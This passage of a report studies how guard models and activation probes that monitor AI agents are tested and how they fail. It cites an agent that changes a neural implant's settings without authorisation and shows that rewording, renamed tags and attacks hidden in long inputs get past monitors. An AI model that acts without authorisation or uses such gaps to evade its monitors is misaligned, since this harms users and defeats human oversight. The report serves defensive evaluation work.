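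Schwarz also got better results by fitting two more elaborate readouts to a broader training set, about 3,000 requests from 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, and setting their thresholds without using the matched pairs. On the main set, the readouts caught 87% to 97% of harmful requests and flagged 13% to 26% of harmless ones. On the other three sets, they caught 56% to 91% of harmful requests. Because both the method and the data changed, it's unclear how much each contributed. Still, the insurer has good reason to train on many harmless runs that involve medical claims, because its predictor is most likely to confuse those with harmful ones.

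### Trajectories that differ only in a tool's description

All of these pairs are requests, and the request in the broker case is innocent. Jiao and Anderson used pairs of whole agent trajectories, which were matched much more strictly. They took 180 pairs from TraceSafe, a benchmark whose unsafe trajectories are edited versions of safe ones. The two trajectories in a pair differ only in the schema of the tool the agent calls, which describes the inputs the tool expects.

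In one pair, a user gives the agent a Twitter username and password, and the agent logs in. In the safe version, the schema names the two inputs "username" and "password" and describes each. In the unsafe version, it names them "u" and "p" and describes neither, so it doesn't show which input should receive the password. A word count of the messages would be the same for both versions.

As the first section described, a direction in the activations of three guard models could rank these pairs, although the guards' outputs did no better than chance. Jiao and Anderson found the direction by averaging the difference in activations between the unsafe and safe members of four-fifths of the pairs at each layer, then tested it on the remaining pairs. In general-purpose models from the same families, it ranked up to 98% of those pairs correctly, slightly more than in the guards. The signal was strongest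 in the middle layers and weaker near the last layer, which a guard uses to produce its label.

The direction might have responded to any badly written schema. To check, Jiao and Anderson made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called, which shouldn't affect the safety of the action. In the model where the direction had ranked 98% of the original pairs correctly, it ranked the trajectory with this control edit above the unedited one only 54% of the time, close to chance. It ranked the unsafe trajectory above the control 96% of the time. This is strong evidence against the simplest shortcut, detecting any badly written schema, because both edits remove the same kind of information but only the edit to the called tool should affect safety.

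The control doesn't rule out every shortcut. All the unsafe trajectories have a poor description of the called tool, so the direction may represent a poor description of a tool in use rather than danger. Jiao and Anderson did not run the agent again after the edits, so the unsafe label marks a hazard that TraceSafe defines, not an observed harm such as a password sent to the wrong place. For the insurer, a comparable control would add two medical lines to a file that the agent opens but doesn't use in its email. The predictor's score should rise when the lines are in the email and stay about the same when they are only in the file.

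### Two kinds of harm in different directions

A predictor that passes this test for one kind of harm may fail it for another. Jiao and Anderson also collected 258 pairs that differ in harmful content. In one pair, a user asks how to modify a commercial drone for aggressive use, and the agent refuses in one version and explains how in the other. The guards' outputs ranked more than 70% of these pairs correctly, a much higher share than for the pairs with edited schemas.

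The activation directions for the two kinds of harm were nearly perpendicular through most layers, with a cosine near 0 (identical directions have a cosine of 1). Two badly estimated directions would also look unrelated, so Jiao and Anderson split the pairs for each kind of harm in half and compared the directions from the two halves. The cosines between halves reached 0.81 in one model and 0.87 in the other, so the estimates were stable and the two kinds of harm did have different directions.

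Each direction also did worse at ranking pairs of the other kind. The two sets of pairs came from different benchmarks, which might have caused the drop, so the researchers repeated the test within ATBench. They first removed the direction that separated all unsafe trajectories from safe ones, then trained a readout for each kind of harm. The readouts had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78 on the kind of harm they were trained on and 0.30 to 0.37 on the other. Removing the shared direction tends to leave two remainders that point in opposite directions, which probably explains why the second range is below 0.5. Regardless of those figures, a developer needs matched pairs for every kind of harm the predictor should catch, because success on one kind is weak evidence of success on another.

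### From readable pairs to a working detector

Jiao and Anderson built a detector called TACIT from these findings. It uses the activations of an unmodified language model to make one judgement about each whole trajectory. They trained it on six benchmarks together and kept trajectories that shared a scenario and request on the same side of the split. The best version, which combines activations from many layers, had a mean macro-F1 of 86.2%. When they held each benchmark out of training in turn, the mean fell to 65.7%. AgentDoG, the strongest guard model in the comparison, scored 61.1% on the same full benchmarks.

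| Benchmark | TACIT, pooled training | TACIT, benchmark held out | AgentDoG as released |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 97.0% | 89.4% | 91.7% |
| ASSEBench | 89.8% | 84.3% | 79.4% |
| ATBench | 94.5% | 58.7% | 61.3% |
| OpenAgentSafety | 72.7% | 57.3% | 49.3% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 56.2% | 41.5% |
| TraceSafe | 86.5% | 48.3% | 43.3% |
| Mean | 86.2% | 65.7% | 61.1% |

TACIT does about as well as guessing on TraceSafe when it is trained only on other benchmarks, even though a direction in the activations ranked the 180 TraceSafe pairs almost perfectly. The pairs cover only two of TraceSafe's twelve attack types, and ranking pairs is easier than classifying every trajectory at one threshold. But the gap also shows that a predictor trained on other benchmarks can fail to use information that is present in the activations. Some of the drop probably comes from the labels, because each benchmark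 defines an unsafe trajectory differently.

TACIT's lead over AgentDoG also depends on the version of TACIT. On a second language model, the best version scored 63.5%, and the plain linear probe scored 58.3%, less than AgentDoG. AgentDoG had an advantage on ATBench because its training data came from the same generator as the benchmark.

Scoring partial trajectories gives another clue about what a detector has learned. In one unsafe trajectory, a patient asks an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant, and the agent later changes them without authorisation. TACIT's score was already 0.81 after the patient's request, before the agent had acted, and it ended at 0.88. Most of the score therefore reflected the topic. The insurer can make the same check by scoring only the employee's request. If that score predicts the label almost as well as the full run's score, the predictor has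 learned to recognise risky requests rather than harmful actions by the agent.

### Edits that should not change the verdict

Matched pairs show whether a predictor responds to harm. The opposite test keeps the harm the same and changes something irrelevant, such as the wording, the customer's name or the branch footer. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) ran this test on six guard models by rewording the responses they scored. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, so it classified the second refusal as unsafe.

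When a guard had confidently judged the original response safe, at least one rewording changed its verdict less than 1% of the time. When it had confidently judged the response unsafe, at least one rewording changed its verdict 36% to 75% of the time. The figures for unsafe verdicts may be based on few responses, since several are round numbers such as 50% and 75%. The same small language model also wrote the rewordings and checked that they kept the meaning, so some rewordings may have changed the meaning enough to make the new verdict correct. The pattern is still worrying for a harm predictor, because rewording was far more likely to change an unsafe verdict to safe than a safe verdict to unsafe.

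Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all versions of a response the same score. They first used the versions' average score as the target. Verdicts became more stable, but mainly because the guards moved towards calling everything safe, and accuracy fell on a separate benchmark. A guard that calls everything safe never changes its verdict, so a stability test means little without a test of recall. With a more cautious target, usually below the middle of the scores, verdicts changed 45% to 81% less often, and accuracy rose for five of the six guards.

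An edit test also needs a control if the predictor is a language model that can give different answers to the same question. Demirkiran and Ernstberger took 64 steps from AgentDojo, half of them safe, and made two kinds of edit. One renamed the tag that marks text from outside sources, and the other replaced tool names with meaningless ones but kept the tools' descriptions. As a control, they changed only the spacing of the input. They asked each hosted model about every version three times, in alternating order.

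With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the guard, renaming the tag reduced the share of blocked steps by 8 percentage points, and renaming the tools raised it by 11. Both effects remained after the researchers subtracted the effect of the spacing. The model still blocked every unsafe step, so all the changes were in the 32 safe ones, where the false alarm rate fell by about 17 points with the renamed tag and rose by about 23 with the renamed tools. A team that tested only one version of the tag or the tool names would have measured a quite different false alarm rate depending on which version it chose.

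The same edits had almost no effect on GPT-5.6 Luna, and renaming the tag changed only 3 of TS-Guard's 64 verdicts. Demirkiran and Ernstberger chose Haiku because its earlier verdicts were the most closely associated with the tag, so its result isn't typical. The edits may also have changed some relevant information. The new tag added useful information by describing the text as untrusted, and the meaningless tool name removed some. Nobody independently checked that the edited steps still deserved the same labels. Before running this kind of test, the insurer should have staff label some edited runs without seeing the originals.

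### Edits that should change it

Some edits should reverse the verdict. If the predictor receives a branch's written disclosure rules, as the section on training environments recommended, replacing a rule with its opposite should change the score. Sadhu and colleagues found that changing the rule often has little effect. Their probe's average AUC was 0.952 with the rule, 0.955 without it, and almost the same with a rule from an unrelated field. When they replaced the violated rule with one that allowed the same conduct, a guard designed to apply written policies changed its verdict in only 7% of cases. The guard had identified the relevant clause more than 90% of the time, so citing a rule didn't show that it had applied the rule.

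They confirmed this with groups of four cases, made by combining two rules with two situations. For example, one rule might require a company to delete records within 90 days, and the other might require it to keep them for at least 90 days. The company deletes its records after 30 days in one situation and after 400 days in the other. Each rule and each situation appears in one violation and one compliant case, so neither the rule nor the situation alone predicts the label. Word counts had an AUC of exactly 0.5, the guard models scored between 0.50 and 0.54, and the best probe trained on these cases reached 0.67.

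A language model that had to answer immediately scored 0.51. On a smaller sample of 40 groups, the same model scored 0.85 when it could reason step by step, and it judged all four cases correctly in about three-quarters of the groups. So the task is solvable, but not by the fast detectors that an operator would prefer to run at every step. The insurer could try the same swap on its own runs by replacing a rule that forbids sending medical details with one that permits it. If the predictor's score stays the same, putting the rules in its input has not prepared it for a branch with different rules, and a slower model may have to judge the cases where the answer depends on the rule.

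## Checking the predictor after deployment

Suppose the insurer has opened its new branch and the predictor now scores 100,000 runs a month. Staff read every run it flags and none of the others, so the insurer knows how many flagged runs were false alarms but not how much harm the predictor missed.

### What unlabelled runs can show

Staff can count missing fields, track the share of scanned files, and compare this month's scores and alarm rate with last month's without labelling anything. But they can't estimate accuracy from these figures without assuming something about how the data has shifted. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that this holds even when a developer knows the exact distributions of the labelled training data and the unlabelled new data.

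With a strong enough assumption, unlabelled runs can be informative. *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) studies how to estimate a new base rate when nothing else has changed. In the simplest version, the insurer solves for the base rate π that explains its alarm rate *A*, given the predictor's recall *R* and false alarm rate *F*:

π = (*A* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*).

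With a recall of 75% and a false alarm rate of 5%, a base rate of 2% produces alarms on 6.4% of runs. If the alarm rate rises to 8.5%, the estimated base rate is 5%, assuming recall and the false alarm rate haven't changed. But the same rise could occur with the base rate still at 2% if scanned files had pushed the false alarm rate to 7.1%. Reading the flagged runs would show which explanation is right.

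### Telling new runs from old ones

A classifier two-sample test checks for a shift by training a classifier to tell new runs from old ones, as in Ben-David and colleagues' estimate of divergence. The insurer would run it as follows:

1. Take equal numbers of old and new runs and label each one "old" or "new".
2. Convert each run into a list of numbers with a language model.
3. Train a classifier on four-fifths of the runs to predict "old" or "new", score the remaining fifth, and repeat until every run has a score.
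4. Calculate the classifier's AUC.
5. Run the same test on two random halves of the old data, to see what AUC to expect without a shift.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used this test in a study that trained language models to refuse harmful requests. Comparing the training prompts with three benchmarks of harmful requests gave AUCs of 0.964, 0.978 and 0.998. Comparing two halves of the training data gave 0.503.

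The test detects whether the data have changed, but it doesn't measure whether the predictor has become less accurate. The benchmark with the AUC of 0.998 was the one that differed most from the training data. After the same standard safety training, one of Kumar and colleagues' models gave harmful responses to 46% of this benchmark's prompts, and another to 2%. Of the three benchmarks, this one had the highest rate of harmful responses for the first model and the lowest for the second.

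At the insurer, a new email footer alone could push the AUC close to 1, while a large rise in harm might barely affect it. If harmful runs went from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 and nothing else changed, even a classifier that recognised every harmful run would have an AUC of only 0.5045, which is 0.0045 above chance. In Kumar and colleagues' test without a shift, the AUC varied by more than that between folds of the data.

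### Shifts that do no damage

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) measured how often shift detectors raise alarms about harmless changes. They tested 15 existing detectors on 14 datasets with models that classify rows of a table. On one dataset of personal incomes, the shift raised the model's accuracy by 9.4 percentage points, yet 12 of the 15 detectors raised an alarm practically every time. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* likewise reports that a hospital patient population changed substantially during the COVID-19 pandemic without a significant effect on the model's performance.

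One way to look for harmful shifts is to measure how often models disagree. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) calls a shift harmful if models that fit the old data about equally well disagree more often on the new data. Nguyen and colleagues adapted this idea by briefly retraining a model to contradict its own predictions on new data while staying correct on some labelled old data. These goals conflict if the new data resemble the old, but the model can achieve both more easily if the new data are unfamiliar, and the method then raises an alarm.

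The researchers tried the method on two models. With the better model for each dataset, it flagged at least 99% of the test batches in six of the seven damaging shifts, and it raised no alarm at least 92% of the time in four of the seven harmless ones. In two of the other three, it nearly always gave a false alarm. These figures are optimistic, since a developer wouldn't know which model would do better, and the researchers chose a setting using data they knew to be shifted. They also prove that no detector of this kind can respond only to damaging shifts, because accuracy depends on whether new data fall where the model makes mistakes, and finding those places requires labels.

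A detector can still help staff decide which runs to label. *Failing Loudly* (2018) suggests labelling the examples that the two-sample classifier most confidently classifies as new and checking the model's accuracy on them. Labelling fifty such runs from the new branch might quickly reveal a problem with false alarms. Probably none of the fifty would be harmful, though, so staff would learn little about recall.

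### Estimating recall from audits

To estimate recall, someone has to read runs that the predictor didn't flag. Suppose, as in the first section's example, that 1 in 1,000 runs is harmful and 75 of the month's 5,070 alarms are real. The other 25 harmful runs are among the 94,930 unflagged ones, so about 1 in 3,800 unflagged runs is harmful. When a run was stopped, staff have to judge what it would have done, as with other selectively labelled data.

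If staff audit 1,000 unflagged runs at random, they have a 77% chance of finding no harmful runs. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with up to 285 missed runs, which would mean a recall of only 21%. Staff would have to read 38,000 unflagged runs to find about ten of the missed ones.

Staff can do better by reading more of the runs that scored just below the threshold, then weighting each audited run by one divided by its chance of being chosen. Suppose 20 of the 25 missed runs are among the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged runs, and staff audit 2,000 of those and 2,000 of the rest.

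| Unflagged runs | Number | Missed harm | Audited | Misses staff can expect to find | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 5,000 | 20 | 2,000 | 8 | 2.5 |
| All others | 89,930 | 5 | 2,000 | 0.1 | 45 |

If they find eight missed runs in the first group and none in the second, they estimate 8 × 2.5 = 20 missed runs in total and a recall of 75/95, or 79%. They have an 11% chance of finding at least one in the second group, where a single missed run would add 45 to the estimate and lower the recall to 54%. Over many months, the estimates of missed harm would average to the true 25, and these 4,000 audits give an estimate as precise as about 8,600 random ones would.

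*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this method for online comments. It argues that a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it, because people make the final judgement. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) favours importance sampling, which gives each item its own chance of selection instead of sorting items into groups.

Measuring harm in low-scoring runs takes a lot of auditing under any sampling scheme. If auditors find no harm in 2,000 of these runs, the predictor could still have missed about 135 harmful runs, which would put recall at 33%. If the predictor can't recognise medical lines in a scanned file, emails like the one to the broker will score low. The auditors also have to compare each email with the customer's file, preferably without seeing the score, because any leak they overlook makes recall look higher.

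Guarantees require even more labels. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) let a classifier give more than one answer when its confidence in any single answer is low. By their formula, the insurer would need at least 86 harmful and 86 harmless labelled runs from the new branch to be 95% confident that the predictor's answers include the right one for 95% of each kind. If 1 in 1,000 runs is harmful, finding 86 harmful ones by random sampling would mean reading about 86,000 runs. They also prove that no amount of unlabelled data can replace those labels if the shift could be of any kind.

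### A sepsis predictor in hundreds of hospitals

Some of the best evidence on deployed predictors comes from medicine. In 2018, Epic Systems, a hospital records software company, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital then tested it on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an AUC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model raised an alarm for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis later in their stay. It also missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

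Much of the gap came from the labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores produced after clinicians had acted. A model can look accurate under Epic's definition by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis, but those predictions don't help the doctor.

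The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model predicted sepsis less well at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had first fine-tuned it on its own records. It performed better than the first version at every site, but the score threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases varied widely across sites.

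| Health system | Base rate | AUC | Threshold for 60% recall | Share of alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Emory's threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan, even though both sites had adapted the model to their own patients. That figure leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model isn't reliable for them. They made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so counting them as missed, recall there would have been about 42%.

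The model was already raising alarms during the study, and an alarm may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that form part of the sepsis label. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's measured accuracy, although sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues avoided this problem in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) by testing the model in "silent" mode, calculating scores without showing them to clinicians. The insurer could do the same for a few weeks at a new branch, but this would let through any harm the predictor would have stopped.

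Tuttle and colleagues analysed 31,951 hospitalisations in two ways. When they took each patient's highest score, the AUC was 0.86 and there were about six false alarms for every real one. When they checked repeatedly whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alarms for every real one. The first method gives better figures partly because it doesn't count false alarms raised long before a patient develops sepsis. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop, to between 0.75 and 0.86 for the next four hours, but their hospitals had fine-tuned the model. If the insurer scores every step of a run, it should report both kinds of figure. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, muting repeat alarms for eight hours lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later real ones.

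### Probes in Gemini

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini, its language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the differences between training data and production traffic that caused trouble. The difference in length caused the most. The attacks in the training data had fewer than 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), while users can send Gemini about a million. To test the probes on longer inputs, the researchers placed attacks before, after or between large amounts of computer code.

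| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention, weighted average over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, using only the highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention, highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts as well | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

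A short attack barely changes a score averaged over a million tokens. Using only the highest scores causes false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has many chances to contain something that looks suspicious. Averaging over ten tokens at a time and taking the highest result mostly avoided both problems. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

An overall error score could have hidden the attention probe's failure on long attacks. Kramár and colleagues combined all their tests into one score, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. The attention probe missed 88% of long attacks but had an overall error of 3.5%, compared with 2.6% for the probe they selected, which used ten-token averages. The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several messages and 42% of attacks that another model had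 rewritten as stories.

These tests used constructed prompts, so they don't measure recall on live traffic. Measuring that would require auditing requests the probe let through. Before opening a branch, the insurer can use the same method by hiding medical lines in files much longer than those in its training data.

### A new threshold, retraining or a person

Before changing the predictor, staff should look for faults in the data. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that fixing technical errors, such as those caused by a new data standard, sometimes restores a clinical model's performance.

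Setting a new threshold is the easiest change, and it may be enough if the predictor still ranks harmful runs above harmless ones. The Epic thresholds suggest that each branch may need its own. Adjusting the threshold online is risky here because it can hide a real rise in harm.

If the ranking itself has failed, the insurer has to retrain the predictor, which requires harmful runs from the new branch. Most of these come from confirmed alarms, but the predictor already catches those. The eight or so missed runs that an audit finds are more useful because they show what the predictor overlooks. The insurer should keep some of them out of training to check whether the new version catches them.

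Either change takes time, and meanwhile the insurer can pass doubtful cases to a person or a slower model. Kramár and colleagues relied on their probe when its score was very high or very low and sent the rest, about 8% of requests, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the uncertainty was large enough that this ranking could be wrong. But harmful runs with very low scores, like the leaks from scanned files, would never reach the second check.

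### Asking a mentor for help

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent can recognise when it should hand over control. They trained an agent in CoinRun, the platform game that Kenton and colleagues used, with the coin always at the far right of the level. In the test the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often ran past it to the right-hand wall. When the agent asked for help, a mentor chose its next action. The mentor was a second agent, trained with coins in varying places.

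In one group of methods, the agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take. This always beat playing without help, but most requests came at the right-hand wall, after the agent had missed the coin. A second group ran an anomaly detector on the game's images or the agent's internal features, and did better. But asking at random moments clearly beat the first group and did about as well as the second, probably because more of the requests came early in the level.

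To find out what the other methods lacked, the researchers trained two programs in the test environment to decide when to ask. The one given the game's images asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one given only the agent's internal features asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, mostly near ledges. The agent had apparently never learned to represent the coin, since running right had always been enough. A harm predictor that relies on an agent's activations could also miss anything that didn't matter in the agent's training.

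Random handovers would help the insurer much less than they helped in the game. A CoinRun level has many steps, so a little help early can put the agent on the right path, but a single email can leak a customer's medical details. If staff had to approve a random 5% of the unflagged runs before any email went out, they would stop only about one of the 25 missed leaks each month. But those approvals, about 4,700 of them, would also serve as a random audit.
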